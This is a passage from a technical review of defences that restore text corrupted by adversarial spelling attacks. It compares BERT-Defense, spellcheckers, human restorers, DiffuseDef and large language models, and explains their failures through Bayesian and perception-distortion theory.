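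| BERT-Defense | haine gave us regulators space to turn us over | 20 |
| A person | hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder | 17 |
| Word recogniser | hainc give us regulafors essacf to tufai rsxrdeo | 20 |
| pyspellchecker | hain give us regulators essay to tufa rsxrdeo | 18 |

The recogniser repaired only part of one word, so its line also shows nearly all the damage.

The original is in lower case because the scoring ignores capitals. Its "us" means the United States, as the Los Angeles Times headline *China gives U.S. regulators access to audit records* (2013) shows. BERT-Defense added a second "us", which can only be the pronoun. The restored sentence appears to be about somebody called Haine who gave regulators room to hand "us" over. It no longer mentions China, access or audits, and a reader who hadn't seen the headline would have little reason to suspect that the original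 did.

The replacements are less arbitrary than they look. The corrupted word "essacf" is only three edits from "space", but six from "access". BERT-Defense chose "space" over the spellchecker's "essay", which was slightly closer, because "space" made sense after "gave us regulators". At the end of the line, it probably split "rsxrdeo" into "us over", since it can both add and remove spaces.

"Haine" is not an ordinary English word. BERT's vocabulary includes word fragments, and joining them can produce a string that no dictionary lists. Here the result can be read as a surname, which is perhaps why Keller and colleagues describe the sentence as grammatical.

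BERT-Defense's invented story and the recogniser's almost untouched text are both 20 edits from the original, so the edit counts do not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

### Nineteen attacks on 400 sentences

For the main experiment, Keller and colleagues took 400 sentences from a standard dataset for testing judgements of sentence similarity and damaged each one under 19 scenarios. Ten scenarios used a single attack type at strength p = 0.3. Four more repeated the phonetic attack at other strengths, two each combined a fixed pair of attacks, and three drew one or two attacks at random for each sentence.

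The attack-agnostic version had a higher MoverScore than both the spellchecker and the recogniser in all 19 scenarios. It also restored a larger share of sentences perfectly, usually by 15 to 35 percentage points. The recogniser performed comparably only on inner shuffles, where its encoding ignores the order of the scrambled letters.

The attack-agnostic version did less well on edit distance. Its output was further from the original than the spellchecker's in 7 of the 19 scenarios: inner and full shuffles, the phonetic attack at every strength from 0.3 upwards, and the heaviest random scenario, which applied two attacks at p = 0.6. The results for that last scenario are below.

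| Defence | MoverScore (higher is better) | Edit distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Defense, attack-agnostic | 0.257 | 22.30 |
| BERT-Defense, domain-specific | 0.441 | 14.00 |
| pyspellchecker | 0.120 | 20.46 |
| Word recogniser | 0.104 | 21.90 |

The attack-agnostic version is more than twice as good as the spellchecker at restoring meaning, but it is the worst of the four by edit distance. The domain-specific version is clearly best on both measures. However, its adjustments target several of the attacks in the benchmark, and a new kind of damage would not trigger them.

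Keller and colleagues write that only the domain-specific version achieved a lower edit distance than the other tools. In their detailed figures, however, the attack-agnostic version also did better than the spellchecker in all but the heaviest of the three random scenarios. It averaged 6.48 edits against the spellchecker's 7.25 with one random attack at p = 0.3, and 11.49 against 12.04 with two.

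The phonetic attack shows the change most clearly, because only its strength varies.

| Phonetic p | MoverScore, BERT-Defense | MoverScore, pyspellchecker | Edits, BERT-Defense | Edits, pyspellchecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.776 | 0.632 | 3.21 | 3.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.569 | 0.397 | 8.77 | 8.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.275 | 13.25 | 11.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.218 | 16.37 | 14.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.194 | 18.45 | 15.81 |

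At p = 0.1, the attack-agnostic version of BERT-Defense is slightly ahead in edit distance. At 0.3 it is half an edit behind, and the gap widens at every step, to 2.64 edits at 0.9. It leads in MoverScore throughout, though its lead shrinks from 0.172 at p = 0.3 to 0.120 at p = 0.9. The recogniser, which is not in the table, does worse than BERT-Defense on both measures throughout, but at p = 0.9 its edit distance is only 0.18 higher.

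### Why the scores disagree

Keller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the defences search. BERT-Defense searches among sensible sentences, so when it misses the right one, it tends to return a mostly different sentence. The spellchecker and the recogniser work on individual words, and when they fail, their output still has many of the original letters.

Edit distance favours leaving text alone. If a defence returns its input unchanged, its edit distance equals the damage the attacker did, whereas a rewritten sentence can end up even further from the original. The untouched "tufai rsxrdeo" is 9 edits from "audit records" and the rewrite "turn us over" is 10, although a reader can learn almost nothing from the damaged text. A low edit distance can therefore mean that a defence repaired the text well or barely changed it.

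The averages also combine successes with failures. In the heaviest random scenario, BERT-Defense restored more sentences perfectly than the spellchecker did, and each of those counts as 0 edits. Its average was nevertheless higher, so the sentences it got wrong must have been much further from the originals. Write a for the share of sentences a defence restores perfectly and D for its average edit distance over all sentences. The average over its failures alone is then

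$$D_{\text{fail}}=\frac{D}{1-a}$$

Since a is larger for BERT-Defense, its failures were at least 9% further from the originals than the spellchecker's (22.30 / 20.46 ≈ 1.09).

The same reasoning weakens the MoverScore result. Suppose BERT-Defense restored 15% of these sentences perfectly, scoring 1 on each, and the spellchecker restored none. The 15% is invented, because Keller and colleagues plot the exact recovery rates without listing them. BERT-Defense's other sentences would then average about 0.126, against 0.120 for the spellchecker. These failures would be hardly any closer in meaning to the originals than the spellchecker's output, and would be 26 edits away on average, compared with 20 for the spellchecker. A large lead in MoverScore can therefore come from the successes, even if the failures preserve none of the message.

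MoverScore is also an imperfect measure of meaning. Zhao and colleagues designed it to give lower scores to text that omits or adds content, or that is too badly formed to convey its meaning. However, neither MoverScore nor any other metric they tested correlated even moderately with human ratings of automatically generated sentences about restaurants and hotels. They suspected that the underlying language models represent names and numbers poorly, and a wrong name or number may be the most harmful error in a restored message.

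Similar metrics have the same weakness. BERTScore also compares word vectors from BERT, but matches each word to its nearest counterpart. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) includes a test in which "seven coworkers" became "eight coworkers", and BERTScore rose by 0.28%.

Chen and Eger tested this more systematically. For each original sentence they prepared a true paraphrase with different wording and a near-copy with one serious error, such as a changed number, a swapped name or an added "not". A good metric should score the paraphrase higher. MoverScore and BERTScore did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Chen and Eger now call refining such similarity measures "a dead-end", although Eger helped to create both MoverScore and BERT-Defense.

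A damaged word that a defence leaves untouched may lower the defence's MoverScore as much as complete nonsense would, even if a person could easily read the word. To reproduce MoverScore's published results, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, used settings that remove punctuation and keep only the first fragment of each word that BERT's tokeniser splits. If the BERT-Defense experiment used these settings too, MoverScore would compare only the first fragment of a string like "rsxrdeo", and that fragment has little to do with the intended word.

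That would favour defences which output real words, whether or not the words are right. MoverScore may also favour BERT-Defense because both use BERT, the defence to choose words and the metric to compare them. Chen and Eger cite research in which metrics gave higher scores to text from the models they were built on. BERT-Defense's lead is too large and consistent to dismiss on these grounds, especially as it also leads on exact recovery. But a score of 0.257 against 0.120 does not mean that twice as much meaning was preserved.

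Some differences in MoverScore between the two versions of BERT-Defense are hard to explain. On keyboard typos at p = 0.3, the attack-agnostic and domain-specific versions had similar edit distances (1.96 and 2.36) but very different MoverScores (0.832 and 0.562). With two random attacks at p = 0.3, the domain-specific version had a much lower edit distance, 6.66 against 11.49, but still had the lower MoverScore. Keller and colleagues do not discuss this.

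None of the three measures counts fluent but wrong sentences. Exact recovery does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Edit distance can give the same result for an invented story and for damaged text left unchanged, as it did with the headline. A middling MoverScore could come from a readable sentence with a few broken words or from a fluent one on a related subject.

Counting fluent wrong restorations directly would require judging whether each output reads as normal English and whether it means the same as the original. People could make both judgements. To compare meaning, Chen and Eger propose models trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In their tests, combining such a model with an existing metric made the metric 15–30% more robust to errors of this kind. This works in an experiment, where the original is available,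 but a deployed defence has only the damaged text.

### People fail in a similar way

The attacks in the Zéroe benchmark are meant to leave text readable, so people are a natural standard for this task. Keller and colleagues recruited 27 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Four people restored each of 400 sentences, 40 from each of nine attack scenarios and 40 undamaged, which made 1,600 restorations. Each participant saw three worked examples and then restored about 60 sentences, taking 44 minutes on average. The 20 native English speakers and seven non-native speakers did not differ significantly in edit distance.

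The attack-agnostic version of BERT-Defense did slightly worse than the human participants overall, and the domain-specific version matched them on all three measures. People did better than BERT-Defense on phonetic attacks, as expected, since they can sound out spellings like "dreyvinn". They struggled with fully shuffled words. On undamaged sentences, which they only had to copy, they made slightly more mistakes than BERT-Defense, so some of their other errors were probably due to carelessness.

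Keller and colleagues observe that people tend to fail as BERT-Defense does, by writing a sensible sentence that has little to do with the original. Their printed example, "Hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder", supports this only in part. Almost all of its words are real, and whoever wrote it clearly tried to make sense of "tufai" and "rsxrdeo". But "dubai suborder" means nothing, and the whole line is not much more grammatical than the spellchecker's, so it falls somewhere between the two kinds of failure. Keller and colleagues based their observation on reading the answers and did not count how often people failed in each way.

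The conditions may have encouraged guessing. Participants received $3 plus a score-based bonus of up to $1, and leaving a blank or copying "rsxrdeo" would presumably have earned them little. Someone who got the same message from a colleague would be more likely to ask what it meant.

When the letters no longer identify a word, a person who has to write something also guesses a word that would make sense, so BERT-Defense's errors are not simply the fault of an old language model.

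### Outputs that fit neither description

The division into fluent errors from whole-sentence methods and broken text from word-by-word methods is a tendency, and BERT-Defense itself breaks it. One test sentence told the reader that "you don't need to have taken classes or earned a degree in your area". Two random attacks had scrambled letters and added accents until hardly a word was intact. The attack-agnostic version returned:

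> no, you do ,' nee ,' not besides of never a degree, you are.

The method changed the text here but did not make it fluent. The output has the stray fragments typical of a word-by-word method, although this method used the context of the whole sentence many times.

The pipeline allows this because it adjusts one position at a time, then takes the best entry at each position separately, without ever searching through all possible sentences. GPT compares at most ten finished sentences, and if all of them are bad, it can only select the least bad. The punctuation probably made the result worse here, since the damaged "don't" left a loose apostrophe and BERT's dictionary includes punctuation marks, which can fill a position.

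The domain-specific version did much better on the same input, returning "you do no' need to have taken classes or have a degree" followed by the correct ending. "Have" nearly paraphrases "earned", and the broken "no'" would not mislead anyone. Knowledge of accents and scrambled letters was enough to turn gibberish into a nearly correct sentence, so the type of failure depends on both how a method searches and how much it can still extract from the damaged letters.

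DiffuseDef, a defence for text classifiers, is a more unusual case because it repairs the input without producing any text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, work on the hidden state, which is the set of numbers a language model computes from a text before a final layer turns them into a label. They trained a small extra network by adding random noise to the hidden states of clean texts and having the network predict the noise:

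$$h_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here h is the clean state, ε is the random noise and t is the number of noise steps. The value ᾱ<sub>t</sub> starts near 1 and falls as t grows, so a larger t leaves less of the original. The defence makes ten slightly noisy copies of each incoming text's hidden state, removes five steps of predicted noise from each copy and passes their average to the classifier.

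This works well for classification. In a test on sorting news articles by topic, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms reduced an undefended BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.4% to 10.2%. A classifier trained with a strong form of adversarial training scored 54.7% under the same attack, and adding DiffuseDef raised that to 84.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean articles.

To see what the procedure does to the meaning, Li and colleagues fed the cleaned hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer, which turned them back into words. Their example is an article about Manchester United's apology to Liverpool over an attack on its website. The attacker had changed "United" to "Nations", and the classifier moved the story from sports to world news. After three steps of noise removal the label was correct again, and after five the decoded text read in part:

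> manchester united have been the to issue an the apology to liverpool

The defence restored "United" but replaced both "forced" and "embarrassing" with "the". The decoded text of the undamaged article also lost "forced" after one step and "embarrassing" after five, though it kept the names of the football clubs and the label stayed correct. Li and colleagues call this abstraction. It probably happens because the defence adds only one step of noise and then removes five, so it also removes some of the original content.

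The decoded line is too ungrammatical to count as a fluent error, and it can hardly count as untouched when even clean words change. It most resembles the neutral "a" used by Pruthi and colleagues, since both methods remove detail without replacing it with a false claim. In DiffuseDef, this loss of detail was a by-product of training.

This example is a single article, and the decoded words only roughly show what the hidden state contains, because the classifier never uses them. The attack was also light, changing one word in the example. Losing "forced" does not matter for sorting news by topic as long as "Manchester United" and "Liverpool" remain. But a system that had to answer questions about the article could no longer tell from the decoded text whether the club had apologised willingly.

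## Why heavy damage produces these two failures

Both failures follow from the same rule for choosing between possible originals, which combines how probable a sentence was beforehand with how well it explains the damaged text. Heavy damage makes the text weaker evidence of the original. A defence that picks a whole sentence can then return a fluent but wrong one, while a defence that picks one word at a time can return ungrammatical output.

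### Prior times likelihood

A restorer receives damaged text x and compares possible originals s. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one:

$$P(s\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(x\mid s')\,P(s')}$$

The prior, P(s), is the probability of the sentence s before we see the input x. The likelihood, P(x | s), is the probability that the damage would turn s into x. The posterior, P(s | x), is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, because the denominator is the same for every candidate. In a restorer, a language model supplies the prior, and a model of typing errors or attacks supplies the likelihood. BERT-Defense's score for each word has roughly this form.

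Psychologists use the same rule to describe human readers. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* traces the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* applies it to the sentence "The gift for the children are under the bed". The writer may have meant one gift and written "are" instead of "is", or meant several gifts and left the s off "gifts". A reader has to weigh how likely each message is and how common each slip is.

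Suppose a message arrives that reads "The drug is not safe", and a language model considers "now safe" ten times as probable as "not safe". Suppose also that the attack replaces each letter, with probability q, by one drawn at random from the alphabet. The two candidates differ in a single letter. If the original had a t there, a t arrives with probability 1 − q + q/26, and if it had a w, a t arrives with probability q/26. The t therefore favours "not" by a factor of

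$$\frac{1-q+q/26}{q/26}=1+\frac{26(1-q)}{q}$$

| Replacement probability q | How strongly the t favours "not" | Posterior probability of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 235 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 27 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 3.9 to 1 | 28% |
| 1.0 | 1 to 1 | 9% |

When q is above about 0.74, "now" is a better guess than "not", even though the message reads "not". At q = 1, the input is equally likely under every candidate, so the restorer returns whichever candidate the language model rates most probable, regardless of the input.

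BERT-Defense doesn't estimate q, but its likelihoods also flatten, because a badly damaged string is about equally far from many words. For example, "wronsing" is about as far from "running" as it is from "rolling".

People show the same shift. In *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, listeners relied more on the sentence context when there was more background noise, and reported a word that suited the sentence instead of the similar-sounding word that was spoken.

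Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, give a clear example with images. They drew pictures from a set of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise, and computed the most probable original. That is the picture x that minimises

$$\frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log p(x)$$

where y is the noisy picture and σ the strength of the noise. The first term measures how badly x fits the noisy picture, and the second is a penalty for a low prior. Raising σ from 1 to 3 makes the first term count for a ninth as much and leaves the second unchanged. Each digit picture had a prior of 1 in 59,400, but the blank had a prior of 1 in 11, because all the blanks are the same picture. As the noise grew, blanks increasingly took over the restorations, although ten in eleven originals contained a digit.

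The most probable single answer can therefore be unlike most of the originals. Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, give the example of a biased coin, where the most probable series of tosses is the same side every time, although a typical series doesn't look like that. Whole-sentence restoration probably has a similar bias towards stock phrases, because a common phrase is a single candidate, while the probability of more specific messages is spread over many. This may partly explain why BERT-Defense lost the number and size of the dogs in "to the dogs running in the grass".

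### "They leave" or "she leave"

A flatter likelihood also spreads the posterior over several sentences, so the restorer has to choose between them. Suppose it sees a damaged two-word message and correctly gives "they leave" a probability of 0.4, "she stays" 0.3 and "she waits" 0.3.

Suppose the candidate sentences are "they leave", with probability 0.4, and "she stays" and "she waits", with 0.3 each. A whole-sentence method picks the most probable sentence, "they leave". A word-by-word method adds up the probabilities of each word at each position and picks the highest. The first word is "she", with 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the second is "leave", with 0.4. The method therefore returns "she leave", which is ungrammatical and was not one of the candidates.

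Even so, "she leave" always has exactly one word right. If the original was "they leave", then "leave" is correct, and otherwise "she" is.

| Output | Both words right | Both words wrong | Average number of words right |
|---|---|---|---|
| they leave | 40% | 60% | 0.8 |
| she leave | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| she stays | 30% | 40% | 0.9 |

No output has a better chance of being entirely right than "they leave", and none gets more words right on average than "she leave". Each is optimal for its own measure:

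$$\hat s=\arg\max_s P(s\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat w_i=\arg\max_w P(w_i=w\mid x)$$

The first formula maximises exact recovery and the second maximises the expected number of correct words.

Lember and Koloydenko studied this choice for hidden Markov models, which are used to infer a hidden sequence from noisy observations. Choosing each position separately gets the most positions right on average, but the resulting sequence may have a probability of zero, as "she leave" does. In one biological data set with only six possible states per position, the two methods differed by more than 13% in accuracy. *Quick Adaptive Ternary Segmentation* (2023) points out that choosing the whole sequence may work poorly when several sequences have similar probabilities. Heavy damage tends to make their probabilities similar.

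A compromise is to maximise the number of correct words but allow only possible sentences. Here that gives "she stays" or "she waits", which tie at 0.9. Lember and Koloydenko found that such a restricted method could still return very improbable sequences.

Mangu, Brill and Stolcke's *Finding consensus in speech recognition* lists a speech recogniser's ten best guesses for a recording of "I'm doing fine". The most probable guess, "I do inside", had a probability of 0.16 and an expected 0.79 correct words, and none of its words were correct. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 0.11 but an expected 1.22 correct words, and two of its three words were correct.

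In the two-word example, the word-by-word method used the full context, because the 0.6 for "she" was calculated from the probabilities of whole sentences. So even with context, the output can be ungrammatical if the last step picks each word separately, as it does in BERT-Defense.

A spellchecker such as Norvig's leaves "rsxrdeo" untouched because it considers only words within two edits of the input, and no word it knows is that close. The limit in effect gives every more distant word a likelihood of zero, so the program can't choose one, however probable it was beforehand.

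With pass-through backoff, the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues probably also leaves heavily damaged words untouched, but for a different reason. When the letters no longer point to one word, the recogniser spreads its probability over many. "Unknown" can then rank first because no single word has much probability, and the backoff keeps the damaged word as it is.

Without such a cutoff or an "unknown" option, a word-by-word method with a flat likelihood would return the most common word at each position. The text decoded from DiffuseDef, in which "the" replaced both "forced" and "embarrassing", looks like a mild case of this.

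### Hidden and destroyed information

Some damage only hides information. Shuffling "china" into "hainc" keeps all five letters, and hardly any other English word has the same ones. A restorer that fails on "hainc" has a poor model of the damage, and a better model can fix that. When Keller and colleagues gave BERT-Defense knowledge of the attacks, MoverScore rose most, by around 0.25, on the two shuffling attacks and the vowel-removal attack.

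Other damage destroys information. If an attacker deletes the name from "Send the money to Anna", the remaining text could also have come from "Send the money to Omar". Whenever two plausible originals could have produced the same damaged text, the posterior is split between them, even for a perfect model of both the language and the attack.

Whether a change hides or destroys information depends on the attack as a whole. Suppose a message contains the number 51. If the attacker always reverses two-digit numbers, the original was 15 and no information is lost. If the attacker tosses a coin for each message and reverses the digits only on heads, both 15 and 51 lead to 51 half the time, so the likelihoods are equal and only the prior can separate them. Shuffling can also destroy a little information, since "listen" and "silent" have the same letters. But context can make up for missing letters,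 as it does for "cr" in "a man is driving a cr".

Destroyed information sets a limit on every restorer. The highest share of sentences that any method can restore exactly is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_s P(s\mid x)$$

which is the probability of the best candidate, averaged over all damaged inputs. If every input were like the two-word message, the limit would be 40%. A better language model can bring a restorer up to this limit, but not past it, as long as the probabilities are right. Where damage only hides information, one sentence has nearly all the posterior probability, and the limit is close to 100%.

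The limit depends on what other information the restorer has. A model with general knowledge can restore a missing "100" in a sentence about the temperature at which water boils, and earlier messages may show who was due to receive the money. But general knowledge cannot restore an arbitrary number in a mathematics problem.

### Accuracy against naturalness

Blau and Michaeli proved that when damage destroys information, a restorer generally can't be both as accurate as possible and perfectly natural. Their argument has four premises:

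1. An original X comes from some distribution of natural signals, and damage turns it into Y. The damage isn't invertible, so Y doesn't always determine X.
2. The restorer produces X̂ from Y alone. It may choose at random.
3. Distortion is the average of a measure Δ(X, X̂) that is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Edit distance qualifies.
4. Naturalness depends on the distance d between the distribution of restored signals and that of originals. It is perfect when the two distributions are identical.

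The last premise has a practical meaning. Suppose an observer sees either an original or a restored signal, with equal chances, and has to tell which it is. The best possible success rate is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV}$$

where d<sub>TV</sub>, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At 0 the observer can only guess.

From these premises, Blau and Michaeli show that no distortion measure can be relied on to give natural output when a restorer minimises it. A measure may happen to do so for one kind of damage, but an arbitrarily small change in the setting can break this. They then define the best naturalness available at a given level of distortion:

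$$P(D)=\min\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

This function never rises as D grows, because a looser limit on distortion keeps every earlier option and adds new ones. If d is convex in its second argument, as most common distances are, the function is convex too. Near either extreme, a small improvement on one measure then makes the other much worse.

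The two-word example shows the tradeoff in text. Suppose the damage destroys everything, so every input looks the same, and the original is "they leave" 40% of the time and each of the other two sentences 30% of the time. The table compares three restorers.

| Restorer | Average number of wrong words | Sentences not exactly right | Observer's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she leave" | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
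| Always "they leave" | 1.20 | 60% | 80% |
| Random draw in the original proportions | 1.14 | 66% | 50% |

The restorer with the fewest wrong words is the easiest to detect. The random draw is undetectable but produces 0.14 more wrong words than that restorer. Always answering "they leave" is best for exact recovery, but it produces more wrong words than the random draw, and an observer would soon notice that the output never changes.

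*Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (Freirich, Weinberger and Meir, 2024) proves that for any finite set of signals and any distortion measure, the lowest possible distortion falls in straight segments as the demand for naturalness loosens. In the example, the lowest number of wrong words falls from 1.14 at a total variation distance of 0 to 1.06 at a distance of 0.4, where the restorer has replaced every "they leave" with "she leave". It then falls half as steeply, to 1.00 at a distance of 1.

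This result applies directly to text because the sentences up to a given length form a finite set. The tradeoff therefore exists for real sentences, although nobody could compute the curve. Even ten positions with 30,000 possible entries each give about 6 × 10<sup>44</sup> sequences.

Blau and Michaeli also show that, for squared error, perfect naturalness never requires more than twice the lowest possible distortion. A restorer that draws at random from the posterior is perfectly natural and has exactly twice that minimum. Squared error makes little sense for sentences, but a similar bound holds for edit distance. Let s* be the single answer with the lowest average edit distance to the original, given the input. The distance from the original to a random draw is at most the distance from the original to s* plus the distance from s* to the draw. The original and the draw have the same distribution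 given the input, so these two distances have the same average, and the average distance from the original to the draw is at most twice the minimum.

The theorem treats naturalness as a property of a system's output as a whole. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), who extended the result to machine translation in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, stress that their theory does not define how natural a single sentence is. One restored sentence can still be both fluent and exactly right. Naturalness also doesn't imply accuracy. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) notes that perfect realism is possible with no information about the source. For example, a program that ignored its input and printed random English sentences would achieve it.

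Flamich and colleagues provide the closest evidence from real text. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence, then picked the best ones under different weightings of accuracy and naturalness. Accuracy fell as naturalness rose, and the curve had the predicted shape. In human ratings of translation systems, accuracy and fluency rose together across the weaker systems but moved in opposite directions across the best ones. However, this evidence comes from translation rather than restoration, and their proof relies on the extra assumption that the standard of natural German doesn't depend on the texts being translated.

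The pattern among the weaker systems probably applies to existing restoration defences. Knowledge of the attacks improved BERT-Defense on both MoverScore and edit distance in the heaviest test, which suggests the original version was well short of any theoretical limit. The tradeoff explains why even the best possible restorer will sometimes fail, but it doesn't show that the particular failures in 2021 were unavoidable.

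### Adding a classifier

A restoration defence often serves a classifier, so getting the right label matters more than recovering the right words. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) adds correct classification as a third goal alongside low distortion and good perceptual quality. The paper assumes that each original signal belongs to one of two classes, that the restorer uses only the damaged signal, and that a fixed classifier c<sub>0</sub> labels the restored signal. It defines C(D, P) as the lowest error rate this classifier can have when average distortion is at most D and the distance between the distributions of restored and original signals is at most P.

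Liu and colleagues first prove that C never rises when either limit loosens, and that C is convex if d is. Their second theorem covers a classifier that adapts optimally to the restored signals. Its lowest error also never rises when a limit loosens, but they suspect that convexity fails. Both proofs use the fact that loosening a limit only adds options. The theorems assume discrete signals, so they apply to text unchanged.

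In the two-word example, suppose a classifier has to flag messages in which somebody leaves. There is a 60% chance that nobody does, so the best label is "no". An ordinary classifier would answer "yes" to "they leave", and presumably to "she leave", and would be wrong 60% of the time. Given "she stays", it would answer "no" and be wrong only 40% of the time. The best outputs for exact recovery, correct words and classification are therefore three different strings. A similar mismatch occurred in practice with Pruthi and colleagues' neutral backoff, which made more word errors than the background model but protected the classifier slightly better.

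Liu and colleagues conclude that distortion, unnaturalness and classification error can't all be minimal at once. Their theorems alone don't establish this, because they show only that the tradeoff curve never rises, which is also true of a flat curve, where there is no tradeoff. For example, when the damage hides information without destroying it, a perfect restorer reduces distortion and unnaturalness to zero, and an optimal classifier loses no accuracy. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) also cites work on compression that found no inherent tradeoff between naturalness and classification. Whether the goals conflict therefore depends on the damage and the task.

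Another of their theorems matters more for the design of a defence. Processing a signal never lowers the error of the best possible classifier, so

$$\epsilon(\hat X)\ge\epsilon(Y)\ge\epsilon(X)$$

where ϵ is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. An ideal classifier that reads the damaged text does at least as well as one that reads the restored text. Lost information doesn't always matter, though. If the classifier only had to decide whether a message mentions a person, all three candidates would give the same answer.

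Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers who know how the damage arises to skip restoration and train a classifier on simulated damage. Developers who don't know this can't build the best classifier for the damaged signal, so Liu and colleagues recommend a fixed classifier and a restorer designed, at least in part, for low classification error. A defender facing new spelling attacks usually doesn't know how the damage arises, so the theorem doesn't make restoration pointless.

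### Inherent uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, studied how uncertain a restoration is, as distinct from how far off it is on average. They define the inherent uncertainty of a problem as

$$N(X\mid Y)=\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{\frac{2}{d}h(X\mid Y)}$$

where h is the entropy, or spread, of the original given the damaged signal, and d is now the number of values in the signal. For a single value with a bell-curve distribution, N is simply the variance. Cohen and colleagues describe it as the information irrevocably lost, and it is zero when the damage is invertible.

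Their main theorem is that the uncertainty of the restorer's error is at least η times the inherent uncertainty N, where η rises from 1 to 2 as the demand for naturalness increases. For a perfectly natural restorer, the minimum is therefore 2N. They measure naturalness more strictly than Blau and Michaeli do, by comparing restored and original signals separately for each damaged input. To be perfectly natural by this measure, a restorer has to draw at random from the posterior. Its error is then the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution, and for bell curves this difference has exactly twice the variance of one draw.

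This "at least twice" is compatible with Blau and Michaeli's "at most twice" because the first describes the spread of the errors and the second describes their average size.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by sharpening low-resolution images and filling in missing parts. No model combined low uncertainty with high visual quality. They mention text only as a subject for future experiments, and the theorem doesn't apply well to it. The theorem assumes that signals are lists of continuously varying numbers, so that subtracting one from another makes sense. Turning sentences into vectors doesn't help, because the possible sentences are then isolated points, for which N is zero, and the theorem would guarantee only that uncertainty is at least zero.

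The idea of inherent uncertainty does carry over. For discrete candidates, the ordinary entropy is

$$H=-\sum_s P(s\mid x)\log_2 P(s\mid x)$$

This is 1.57 bits for the two-word message, nearly as much as the 1.58 bits for three equally probable sentences. It would be zero if the damage had only hidden the message. The factor of two has no such counterpart for text.

### Returning several candidates

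A defence doesn't have to return a single sentence. It could pass all three candidates and their probabilities to the downstream classifier, which could label each candidate and add up the probabilities for each label. The classifier would get a 40% chance that somebody leaves and correctly output "no". The restorer would not have to choose between "they leave", "she leave" and "she stays".

For classification, this objection is largely right. The tradeoffs apply to a single restored signal, whereas a full list of possible restorations with correct probabilities lets a classifier do as well as the damaged text allows. Speech recognition has long used similar lists, such as the confusion networks built by Mangu and colleagues, which give the competing words at each position with their probabilities.

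But the form of the list matters. A confusion network for the two-word message would give "she" 0.6 and "they" 0.4, followed by "leave" 0.4, "stays" 0.3 and "waits" 0.3. A program that treated the positions as independent would assign the impossible "she leave" a probability of 0.24 and "they leave" only 0.16. Listing whole sentences avoids this, but ten words with three candidates each allow 59,049 combinations, and a list of the best few may leave out most of the probability.

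The probabilities also have to be roughly right, which is hard to ensure under attack. BERT-Defense assumes that an attacker damages each word independently and that each edit lowers a candidate's probability by the same factor. Neither assumption comes from data on real attacks, and an attacker can violate both.

Even a perfect list of possible original texts cannot recover information that the damage destroyed. It can narrow a payment's recipient to Anna or Omar, which gives the system a reason to stop and ask the sender. If the system must send the money anyway, it still has to pick one of them.

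## Large language models as restorers

BERT-Defense's failures may partly reflect the age of its language models, which date from 2018. Newer models restore scrambled letters far better, often without any training for the task, but they still produce fluent text with a different meaning. Because they can rewrite any part of the input, they also change text that was already right.

### GPT-4 and fully scrambled sentences

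In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of every word in 418 sentences from news reports and asked language models to recover the originals. In one example, GPT-4 turned "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna" into "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament". The reports dated from March to August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

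The researchers compared the edit distance left after restoration with the distance the scrambling had created:

$$\text{recovery rate}=1-\frac{\sum_i ED(\text{original}_i,\text{restored}_i)}{\sum_i ED(\text{original}_i,\text{scrambled}_i)}$$

A perfect restorer gets 100%, and one that returns its input unchanged gets 0%. A negative rate means the output is further from the original than the scrambled text was. The table shows some of the results for models given no worked examples.

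| Text | Average edits from the original | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled input | about 135 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.5 | 95.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.8 | 77.9% |
| text-davinci-003 | 109.6 | 18.6% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 136.5 | below 0% |
| Falcon-180b | 159.4 | below 0% |
| Llama-2-70b | 180.8 | below 0% |

Llama-2-70b's output was about 46 edits further from the original than the corrupted input was. The model may have rewritten the sentences wrongly, as BERT-Defense did under heavy attack, or kept writing past the end of the sentence. Flan-T5-xxl's output was about as far from the original as the input was, which would happen if the model mostly copied the scrambled words. Edit distance alone can't confirm any of these explanations.

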